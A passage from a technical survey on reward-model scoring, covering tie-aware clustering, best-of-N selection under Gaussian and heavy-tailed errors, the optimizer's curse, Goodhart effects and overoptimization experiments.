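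For example, seven of Skywork V1's Wimbledon scores are −1.3 for Djokovic, −1.7 for Strýcová, −8.2 for Hsieh, −15.4 for Cabal, −18.8 for Sock, −19.3 for Farah and −21.9 for Hingis. Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8 for this reward model. Djokovic and Hsieh differ by 6.9. If every dropout standard deviation is 2, the probability that they are within 10 points of each other is 86%, which is above p*, so they can share a cluster.

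The method produces two clusters, a higher one with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh and a lower one with the other two champions and both wrong answers. Before clustering, the scores ranked nine of the ten unequal pairs correctly and tied none of the 11 equal pairs. Afterwards, they rank six unequal pairs correctly, tie the other four, and tie five of the equal pairs. The average of the two measures rises from 45% to 53%, but the scores no longer distinguish Cabal from a wrong answer.

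Cabal and Hsieh are one step apart, even though their scores are close enough that the pair would pass the test on its own. Some inconsistency of this kind is unavoidable. Deutsch and colleagues point out that if the scores are 1, 2 and 3 and the tolerance is 1, the first two tie and the last two tie, but 1 and 3 do not. Reward clustering makes ties consistent by separating some responses that are quite similar.

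The choice of Δ matters. It is 0.08 for ArmoRM, whose eight scores on the Wimbledon question all lie within 0.053 of one another. Unless the dropout standard deviations were above about 0.023, the method would put all eight answers in one cluster and give them all the same score.

Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p* for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts whose equally good responses they had labelled. Such settings may not transfer well to new data, judging by work on translation metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues applied a tolerance from one year's Chinese-English data to the next year's, it fitted poorly, perhaps because the share of tied pairs had risen from 23% to 41%. For English-German, though, a tolerance from another year changed accuracy by only about 2% in relative terms.

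### Results on prompts with several right answers

The main test of reward clustering used the Ties subset of *RewardBench 2*, which has 102 manually written prompts (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). One of them, "Name a color of the rainbow", has seven right answers. The benchmark's own score for the subset combines two pass-or-fail tests. A reward model passes the accuracy test on a prompt if every right answer outscores every wrong one. It passes the margin test if the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the range of scores among the right answers.

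A reward model's score on the Ties subset depends heavily on the language model it was trained from. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several language models on the same preference data. The one based on Tulu 8B SFT scored 60.6 on Ties and the one based on Qwen 7B Instruct scored 87.6, although their averages over the whole benchmark were only five points apart.

Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the margin test still allows a good deal of oversensitivity, so they measured pairwise discriminative ability and specificity on the same prompts. They treated all right answers as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and used a tolerance of 0.10, or a tenth of the spread of scores for that prompt. They chose this value because it gave the raw scores their best results in most settings, which makes the comparison fairer to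 them.

| Reward model | Scores | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | Raw | 99.2% | 42.4% | 70.8% |
| Skywork V1 | Clustered | 97.4% | 52.5% | 74.9% |
| Skywork V2 | Raw | 98.1% | 45.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork V2 | Clustered | 96.0% | 50.4% | 73.2% |
| GRM | Raw | 97.0% | 41.4% | 69.2% |
| GRM | Clustered | 82.6% | 78.5% | 80.6% |
| ArmoRM | Raw | 93.3% | 35.4% | 64.4% |
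| ArmoRM | Clustered | 85.4% | 56.0% | 70.7% |

The raw scores confirm that oversensitivity is common. All four reward models ranked at least 93% of unequal pairs correctly but treated fewer than half of the equal pairs as ties. Clustering raised the average for every model.

The two Skywork models lost about two points of discriminative ability, ArmoRM lost eight and GRM lost 14. Most of GRM's lost wins probably became ties rather than reversals, because the method merges neighbouring scores. If so, counting each tie as half a win would put GRM's ranking accuracy at about 90%, still well below the 97% for raw scores.

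The gains for the Skywork models are less certain. Skywork V2's average rose by 1.5 points, with reported standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.9. For Skywork V1, the test of dropout samples described earlier found almost no gain from clustering.

Clustering lowered the benchmark's own score for all four models. Skywork V1 fell from 80.2 to 69.8 and GRM from 67.7 to 45.1. Most of the drop came from the accuracy test, where GRM's pass rate fell from 83% to 35%, because a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails a prompt. Margin test results improved for every model except Skywork V2. Viswanathan and colleagues respond that the benchmark's score tolerates oversensitivity. They are right, but the accuracy test also detects a real loss, because a reward model that ties a wrong answer with a right one gives no reason to choose the right one.

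Splitting scores at the median did worse than leaving them unchanged. For all four models, the median split's average was between 62% and 64%, and its discriminative ability was between 66% and 68%. So the theorem's advantage does not hold for an arbitrary threshold, and clustering's gains depend on better-placed boundaries.

How much specificity matters depends on how developers use the scores. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found that overall RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection, but scores on the Ties subset correlated less closely. They note that none of their selection tasks directly tested the skill that Ties measures. Specificity may matter more in reinforcement learning, where Viswanathan and colleagues found that coarser rewards often led to better policies.

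### Teaching a reward model about ties

Coarsening repairs scores after training, but developers could also collect labels that record ties. The Bradley-Terry model has no place for such labels, so *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses two older extensions. In the Rao-Kupper model, a response has to win by a margin α before the annotator is likely to prefer it. If g is the score of a minus the score of b, then

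P(a preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(α − g)) and P(b preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(α + g))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With α = 1, two responses with equal scores tie 46% of the time, and responses whose scores differ by 3 tie 10% of the time. A tie label is therefore evidence of a small gap, and training on it pulls the two scores together. The Davidson model behaves similarly but makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities.

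*Beyond Binary Preferences* uses labels that record how strongly an annotator prefers one response over another. Its reward models predicted the strength of preference to within one level about 85% of the time on new data. Unlike a forced choice between Djokovic and Farah, both kinds of label train the network to give equally good responses similar scores, though neither makes the scores exactly equal.

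Forced choices also distort the evaluation of machine judges. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies items for which several ratings are reasonable. Standard validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

The main obstacle is the lack of human preference data that includes ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties, but without a human-annotated dataset that contains them, because collecting one is slow and expensive.

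## Selecting the highest-scoring response under Gaussian errors

A response can win best-of-N selection because it is good, because error raised its score, or both, so the winning score usually overstates the winner's quality. If true utility and score error are both normally distributed, short formulas give the winner's expected quality and the expected overstatement.

### How much to discount a high score

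Suppose that true utility varies normally among a language model's responses to a prompt. Measure it in standard deviations from its average, so that u has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and the offset d is the average score. The error is independent of u. Among responses with score r, the density of u is then proportional to

exp(−u²/2) · exp(−(r − d − s·u)²/(2σ²))

The first factor reflects how common responses of utility u are. The second reflects how often the error has the size needed to turn that utility into a score of r. Their product is another normal density, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

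E[u | r] = s(r − d)/(s² + σ²)

A user who ignored the error would estimate the utility as (r − d)/s. The correct estimate is smaller by the factor

s²/(s² + σ²) = ρ²/(1 + ρ²) = c²

On average, the share of a response's score advantage that reflects real quality is the signal variance divided by the total variance of the scores. This share is 80% for a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, 50% for a ratio of 1 and 20% for a ratio of 0.5. With a ratio of 1, a response that scores 3 standard deviations above average has an expected quality only 1.5 standard deviations above average.

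### What best-of-N gains

Let M_N be the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables. The scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²), so the highest of N scores is on average M_N·√(s² + σ²) above d. The selection uses nothing except the scores, so the discount applies to the winner as it does to any other response with the same score. The winner's expected utility is therefore

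s/(s² + σ²) · √(s² + σ²) · M_N = c·M_N

This is the gain over a randomly chosen response, in standard deviations of true utility. A perfect reward model would gain M_N, so the proxy correlation c is the fraction of that gain the real one achieves. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for responses represented as Gaussian vectors and a reward model whose scores also depend on irrelevant directions.

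The table shows the result for a ratio of 1, which makes c about 0.71. The third column, M_N/c, is the quality we would infer by taking the winning score at face value.

| N | M_N (gain with a perfect reward model) | Promised quality | Delivered quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

On average, the highest-scoring response's true quality is half its score at every N, but the gap between the two grows with N, from 1.25 standard deviations with 16 responses to 1.66 with 64.

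Extra samples are an inefficient substitute for a better reward model. Gaining 1.25 standard deviations takes 6 responses with a perfect reward model, 16 with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, and about 230 with a ratio of 0.5. Returns also diminish as samples are added. With a ratio of 1, going from 16 to 64 responses adds 0.41 standard deviations, and going from 64 to 256 adds 0.34.

For large N, M_N is close to √(2 log N), but Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this approximation is poor for small N. For four candidates, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

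### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts studied this gap between estimated and true value before anyone applied it to reward models. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard normal error. The highest estimate, and therefore the expected disappointment, averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

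Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less than the original paper reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation. If the true values of three options are −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the reported 0.22, although the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

Ben-Haim gives a short proof that does not assume normal errors. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's. When estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the winner's averages at least zero.

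Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how much the options vary. In the Gaussian model, this means multiplying the face-value estimate by c². The forecast is then right on average, so a developer who uses it won't expect too much of best-of-N selection. The selected response stays the same, however, because multiplying every estimate by the same positive number preserves their order. The discount also requires knowing c, which is difficult to estimate for a real prompt.

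### Regressional Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, occurs when the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) identifies regressional Goodhart with the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable because no real measure is exact. A second form, extremal Goodhart, occurs when selection reaches cases so unusual that the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.

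Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state the discount as a general identity. Let X be the true reward and Z an independent error, and suppose that the reward model reports their sum. Then

E[X | X + Z = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) + ε

The identity requires X to be normal. If Z is normal too, the remainder ε is zero and the identity is exact. If Z has some other continuous distribution but always lies within δ of its mean, ε becomes negligible compared with Var(Z) as δ shrinks. The identity therefore holds approximately for small errors with almost any distribution at a given score, but large errors must be Gaussian.

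Regressional Goodhart weakens the correlation between score and quality among the highest-scoring responses, but their average quality is still higher than that of any lower-scoring group. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error is normally distributed, this correlation falls to zero only very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the correlation is 0.71 across all responses, it is about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores and 0.22 among the top 0.01%.

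Hu and Tang tested the discount on Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. Each program kept the rewrite that scored highest on a small set of test questions. For each batch of rewrites, Hu and Tang compared the winner's advantage over the batch average on those questions with its advantage on other questions. With 16 selection questions, the advantage on other questions was between 1% and 51% of the advantage on the selection questions, depending on the setting. Across set sizes from 8 to 256, the Gaussian formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. The formula was less accurate when the rewrites' true effects were heavy-tailed.

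This result supports the formula in a case where its assumptions are plausible. The errors came from the chance selection of test questions, and averaging over questions makes such errors roughly normal. A reward model's errors have no comparable reason to be normal.

### Slower improvement without a reversal

M_N increases with N, so c·M_N also increases whenever ρ is positive. The Gaussian model's central prediction is therefore that a low signal-to-noise ratio slows the improvement from best-of-N selection but never reverses it. For a developer with a poor reward model, extra samples waste computing power but do no harm.

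Gui and colleagues prove the prediction for any distribution of utility, not just a normal one, provided that the error is Gaussian, independent of utility and has constant variance σ². The slope of expected utility against the score is then Var(u | r)/σ², which cannot be negative. Sampling more responses tends to raise the winner's score, so its expected utility cannot fall.

For example, suppose that one answer in ten is correct and ρ is 2. Best-of-N selection returns a correct answer 61% of the time with 16 samples and 87% of the time with 64. With a perfect reward model, these rates would be 81% and 99.9%, the probabilities that at least one of the samples is correct.

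The condition that ρ is positive has to hold on each prompt. If it fails on some prompts, average accuracy can rise and then fall as N grows, even when the errors on every prompt are exactly Gaussian. Suppose that half of the answers to every prompt are correct, and that ρ is 2 on 60% of the prompts and −1 on the other 40%, where the reward model tends to prefer wrong answers. Average accuracy is then 50% for a random answer, 64% with 16 samples and 61% with 512. Accuracy on the first group is already close to 100% at N = 16 and can barely rise further, while accuracy on the second group keeps falling.

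This cannot happen if utility is normal on every prompt, because the gain on each prompt is then a constant times M_N. The average over prompts is also a constant times M_N, so it can rise or fall throughout but cannot peak.

### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues ran the first large test of how true quality changes as selection becomes stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, selected responses by proxy score, and tracked the gold reward.

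They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of selected responses is from the original one. For best-of-N selection it equals log N − (N − 1)/N. With x as the square root of the divergence, the average gold reward followed the curve

gold gain = x(α − βx)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve is a parabola that peaks at x = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using values of N up to 1,000 and then tested it with N up to 60,000, where it made accurate predictions. For reinforcement learning, they fitted x(α − β log x) instead, which also rises and then falls.

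The Gaussian model accounts for the first term. For every N from 2 to 60,000, M_N is between about 1.28 and 1.35 times x, so the model predicts an almost straight line with a slope of roughly 1.3c. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart.

The Gaussian model has no counterpart to the second term, −βx². Gao and colleagues note that if regressional Goodhart were the only problem, the gold reward would always increase with the proxy reward. The gold reward eventually fell, so either the noise violated the assumptions or there was another cause. They expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which fits this explanation, but the experiment did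 not isolate the cause.

The proxy scores also departed from the model. If they had been normally distributed on each prompt, the winner's average proxy score would have been nearly linear in x. Gao and colleagues found that it curved downwards enough for a straight line to fit poorly, so the highest scores were less extreme than a normal distribution would produce.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a much higher proxy score, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water through, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold reward is therefore a questionable measure of true quality, but the experiment needs only a fixed target that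 the proxies imitate imperfectly.

### Declines with other reward models

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) later repeated the synthetic design with two gold reward models. With one, the gold reward hardly dropped as selection became stronger, and the paper concludes that regressional Goodhart dominated. With the other, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all proxies.

Yu and colleagues measured actual correctness instead of a gold score. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model and selected among them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on harder maths problems and from 17.3% to 1.7% on difficult reasoning tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute the declines to unusual responses that the reward model scores too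 highly. In one case, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers to a word problem was a long, step-by-step solution with the wrong result.

Their theory does not explain these declines. It assumes that true and proxy rewards are jointly normal, which implies a gain proportional to M_N, and M_N keeps rising with N. It shows that penalising unusual responses can beat ordinary best-of-N selection, but not that ordinary selection gets worse as N grows. Because correctness is binary, prompts with negative ρ could also have contributed to the measured declines. Separate curves for each question would help show whether they did.

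Gui and colleagues found more favourable results on maths. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 256 answers per question, on GSM8K and on harder problems, and scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the eight curves showed a statistically supported decline. A decline could still appear beyond 256 answers.

### How much selection the preference data can support

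Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave better results but could not fit a clean formula to the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies were barely better than chance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive a formula from a simplified model of the problem.

Their model has a large collection of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed true reward. A prompt makes a random fraction p of these responses relevant, and a developer has n comparisons to learn from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove that no policy whose KL divergence from the original is at most K can gain more, in standard deviations of true reward, than

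√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pn)})

The minimum contains two separate limits, the first of which is the strength of selection. A policy with a divergence of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables is at most √(2K).

The second limit is the amount of information in the comparison data. The n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so their expected quality is only average. At best, the policy finds the best of the 2pn relevant responses in the data. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons cover at most about 600 relevant responses, and the gain cannot exceed 3.6 standard deviations however many responses the developer samples.

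The proof also works when annotators make random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model. For both kinds of labels, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the limit, so the limit's general form cannot be improved. The practical advice is to let K grow in proportion to log n, because less selection wastes information in the data and more selection risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

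To test the formula, they used a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, found the N that gave each proxy its highest average gold reward, and plotted this peak against n.

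A curve of the form a + b·√(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation (R²) in the peaks for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, compared with 80.3% for growth proportional to √n and 57.1% for growth proportional to n. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, it explained 97% to 99%. With noisy labels, tested only on the two smaller sizes, it explained about 95% to 96%. The same pattern appeared when an idealised form of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-N selection.

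The evidence is strong for very slow growth but weaker for growth with the square root of log n. For the smallest proxies, a curve in log n without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fitted slightly better than the square root when labels were noisy. The larger proxies favoured the square root when labels were noiseless. Each curve had a free starting level a and slope b, so the fits test the shape of the growth but not the size of the gain that the theory permits.

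The theory also assumes that a policy learns nothing about responses that do not appear in the comparisons. Taken literally, this means the proxies should have gained nothing, since all the test prompts were new. They did gain, because neural networks generalise from one response to similar ones. The fraction p represents this generalisation, but nobody has measured it independently.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias compare reward optimisation to choosing among independent Gaussian variables with noisy information. Those variables represent the true rewards, so a good fit provides little evidence about the distribution of the score errors. Even the true rewards were only roughly normal. On each of four prompts that Aouad et al. examined closely, the gold scores had a longer tail on the low side, most clearly on a creative writing prompt.

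Their theory and the Gaussian error model also disagree about large N. With a fixed ρ, c·M_N grows without limit, whereas the information limit in their theory stops the growth once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons. This happens because the spread of the theory's errors varies between responses, as the data provide information about some responses and none about the rest.

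But the information limit produces a plateau, not a decline. The proxy in their proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, which is another form of Smith and Winkler's remedy. These scores are correct on average, so stronger selection cannot make the result worse. A trained reward model has no such guarantee. Its true reward declines under stronger selection only if high scores are so misleading that the top-scoring responses are worse than those just below them. Heavy-tailed errors can cause this, as can errors whose size depends on the quality of the response.

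## Heavy tails, unequal spread and dependent errors

Whether a larger N can make best-of-N selection worse depends on the responses with the very highest scores. To see why, rank a language model's responses to a prompt by score, and let g(q) be the average true utility of responses at quantile q. For example, g(0.99) is the average utility of responses that outscore 99% of the others. The quantile of the highest of N scores has density N·q^(N−1), so the selected response has expected utility

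∫₀¹ g(q)·N·q^(N−1) dq

With N = 64, half of the selected responses come from the top 1.1% of scores. Reward-model errors confined to that region can ruin selection while barely changing pairwise accuracy.

Gui and colleagues use this formula to prove that, as N grows, expected utility cannot change direction more often than g does. If g always rises, a larger N never lowers expected utility. If g rises and then falls, expected utility rises to a single peak and then declines. In the Gaussian model with a positive ρ, g always rises. It can fall if the errors have heavier tails, if bad responses have more widely spread scores than good ones, or if the error depends on quality in some other way.

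### Heavy-tailed errors

An error η is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx)·P(η > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Kwa and colleagues assume that error and utility are independent, and study what happens as the minimum score for accepting a response keeps rising.

Their first result is for errors so light-tailed that P(η > x + 1)/P(η > x) tends to zero, as it does for Gaussian errors. If utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the accepted responses then grows without limit as selection becomes stricter. The second result is for errors that are heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense. If the tail of utility is sufficiently lighter than that of the errors, the average utility of the accepted responses returns to the average over all responses, so the strictest selection does no better than choosing at random. Kwa and colleagues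 call this catastrophic Goodhart.

When errors are Gaussian, a very high score most likely comes from a high utility combined with a large error. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, the score is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from a fairly high utility and a fairly large error together, and a response of any quality can have an enormous error.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any average score we like while keeping its KL divergence from the original language model as small as we like. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so errors above a million have probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 gains at least 10 points of average score. Its divergence is only about 0.0003, because it otherwise behaves like the original model. If utility is light-tailed, such a small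 divergence can hardly change its average, so nearly all of the gain is error. They also show that if the scores are light-tailed, a limit on the divergence limits the average score. If error and utility are also independent, and utility is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises expected utility without limit.

Strictly speaking, no real reward model has heavy-tailed errors, because a language model with a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses. A heavy-tailed model is still appropriate if the errors look heavy-tailed over the range that selection can reach.

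In a simulation, Kwa and colleagues drew utility and error independently and selected the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 draws. Utility had twice the standard deviation of the error, so score and utility had a correlation of about 0.89. With Gaussian errors, the selected draw's utility kept rising as the number of draws increased. It rose and then fell when the errors were lognormal or came from Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped distribution whose tails are heavier when it has fewer degrees of freedom. The decline began at around 100 to 1,000 draws in five of these six settings, and at around 100,000 in the other.

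### Three outcomes for bounded utility

Neither threshold result covers errors with exponential tails, and many measures of quality, such as correctness, have an upper limit. Gui and colleagues cover both cases. With two levels of utility, a good response reaches score r with an error of r − d − s, and a bad one needs an error of r − d. If p is the density of the error, the evidence that the response is good is

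log p(r − d − s) − log p(r − d)

The evidence is the amount by which log p falls over an interval of length s. For Gaussian errors, log p falls ever more steeply, so the evidence grows without limit. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and exponential tails, so log p falls at a constant rate and the evidence levels off. For Student t errors, log p flattens out at large errors, so the evidence shrinks toward zero.

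For ρ = 2, the table shows how much each score multiplies the odds that a response is good. All three error distributions have the same standard deviation, and the first column gives the score in those standard deviations above the average bad response.

| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 17 | 25 |
| 3 | 55 | 17 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 17 | 6.8 |
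| 10 | 66 million | 17 | 2.4 |

At a score of 2, the t distribution gives the strongest evidence of the three, because most of its errors are small. It gives weaker evidence only at scores that are rare in an ordinary sample.

Gui and colleagues prove that the same three outcomes hold for any bounded utility. As N grows, expected utility approaches its maximum if the errors are Gaussian, and levels off between the average and the maximum if they are Laplace. For example, if one answer in ten is correct and ρ is 2, Laplace errors limit best-of-N selection to 65% accuracy, however many answers the developer samples. With Student t, lognormal and other heavy-tailed errors, expected utility returns to the average as N grows, so if any N does better than random selection, some finite N is the best.

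They also find that if the log density of the error, log p, is concave, a higher score never lowers expected utility, whatever the distribution of utility. For every other error distribution, there is a utility taking only two values whose expected value is lower at some higher scores than at lower ones. The Gaussian assumption is therefore stronger than necessary to conclude that a larger N does no harm. But concavity does not guarantee that selection eventually finds the best responses. Laplace errors also have a concave log density, and with them it does not.

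### Whether selection fails, and at what N

According to Gui and colleagues' theory, the tail determines whether selection fails, and the correlation between score and utility determines the N at which it fails. They tested this in 162 simulated settings with N up to 512. In the main 54 settings, utility was spread evenly over a bounded range and the correlation ran from 0.5 to 0.95. As N grew, expected utility peaked and then fell in all 24 settings with Student t errors of 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, but it never fell with Gaussian or Laplace errors.

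With 2.5 degrees of freedom, improving the reward model by raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss by about 40%, but did not eliminate it.

The second half of the summary is too simple, however, because the tail also affects where the peak falls. At a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at N = 32 with 2.5 degrees of freedom and at N = 128 with 6. For poor reward models, the correlation may hardly matter. Gui and colleagues calculated the best N for two equally common levels of utility and t-distributed errors with 3 degrees of freedom. It was 11 at both error sizes they tried, which correspond to correlations of about 0.28 and 0.10.

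The return to the average can also be extremely slow. With ν degrees of freedom, the remaining gain eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν). Halving that gain then takes 8 times as many samples if ν is 3, and about a billion times as many if ν is 30. In the simulations, errors with 30 degrees of freedom looked as harmless as Gaussian ones.

For this reason, no test with a limited number of responses can prove that a larger N is safe. Suppose a reward model has Gaussian errors except on one response in 100,000, where the error is heavy-tailed. With N = 1,000, these rare errors change the accuracy of best-of-N selection by at most one percentage point. As N grows further, the highest scores increasingly go to responses with heavy-tailed errors, and accuracy falls back to that of a random choice. The nearly normal histograms of real scores described earlier could not have revealed errors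 this rare.

### Good and bad responses with different spreads

Selection can fail even if all errors are Gaussian. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are bad, with scores that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The other half are good, with scores that have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A good score minus a bad score has mean 2 and variance 1 + 4 = 5, so pairwise accuracy is Φ(2/√5), or 81%.

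At score x, the evidence that a response is good is

log 2 + x²/8 − (x − 2)²/2

The log 2 arises because the narrower distribution is taller. The evidence is strongest at a score of about 2.7, where 80% of responses are good. It then declines and reaches zero at about 4.6, so a response that scores higher than that is more likely to be bad. At a score of 6, only 6% are good. Fewer than 1% of all responses score above 4.6, so pairwise accuracy barely reflects them, but best-of-N selection seeks them out:

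| N | Chance that the selected response is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 16 | 67% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 512 | 17% |

If the two groups had equal spreads and the same 81% pairwise accuracy, the highest-scoring of 64 responses would be good 96% of the time. If the spreads were swapped, so that the good responses had the wider one, pairwise accuracy would still be 81%, but the highest-scoring response would be good more than 99.9% of the time. We therefore cannot predict the result of selection from pairwise accuracy without also knowing the spreads.

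In general, the highest scores come from the level of utility with the widest spread. When the spreads differ, the evidence contains a term in x², which outweighs the term in x from the difference in averages when x is large enough. Gui and colleagues prove that if a single level is noisiest, expected utility tends to that level's utility as N grows. If that utility is below average, selection does worse than a random choice for large enough N.

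The paper simulates 12 settings of this kind. When the spread increased with utility, performance was best at the largest N. When the spread decreased with utility, performance in four of the six settings peaked, at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32, and then declined. In the worst case, expected utility fell below that of a random response. In one of the four settings with a decline, the reward model still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

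It is unclear whether real reward models' scores more often vary more among correct answers or among wrong ones. Scores for wrong answers might vary more, because there are more ways to be wrong, but ArmoRM's eight Wimbledon scores have a much wider spread among the correct answers.

### Errors that depend on quality

Unequal spread is a special case of dependence between error and utility. The error can average zero at every level of utility and still vary more at some levels than at others. Independence requires the entire distribution of the error to be the same at every level.

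The assumption that error is independent of utility is the hardest of the Gaussian model's assumptions to defend. The assumptions about tails and spread might be approximately right by luck, but error and utility are both functions of the same text, so the features that bias a reward model's scores can also affect quality directly. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour citations will overrate an answer with invented ones, which also make the answer worse. Yu and colleagues likewise blame spurious correlations for the overrated responses in their tests.

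Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by elimination. Gao and colleagues measured declines in true reward, which light-tailed, independent errors should not cause. Open reward models appear to have light-tailed scores, so Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on utility. They acknowledge that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, and that OpenAI's reward models might differ from open ones.

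They also show that it is not enough for errors to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. In their counterexample, utility has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise, so the reward model scores the best responses correctly. About one response in a billion scores above 6 because its utility is above 6, but about one in 800 is a mediocre response that scores above 6 because of a large positive error. A strict threshold therefore accepts almost only mediocre responses.

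Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average utility in this example as 0, but the correct value is 1, because the mediocre responses with utility close to 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since the average would grow without limit if the errors were independent and Gaussian.

If utility has only two levels, good and bad, we need no assumptions about the error, only the ratio of the density of good responses to the density of bad ones at each score. Selection ultimately succeeds if this ratio grows without limit at the highest scores, and returns only bad responses if the ratio falls to zero. Estimating the ratio requires labelled responses, because a histogram of all the scores mixes the two groups.

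### Failures on real tasks

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in PPE, a public benchmark that includes 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five tasks with checkable answers. The tasks cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and Python programming. Pairing each task with each of 13 reward models gave 65 pairings. For each pairing, they calculated the tail excess, which is the proportion of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses minus the proportion among all 32.

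The tail excess was negative in only six pairings, all of them on the programming task, MBPP+:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best N | Accuracy lost between best N and N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
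| Starling 7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

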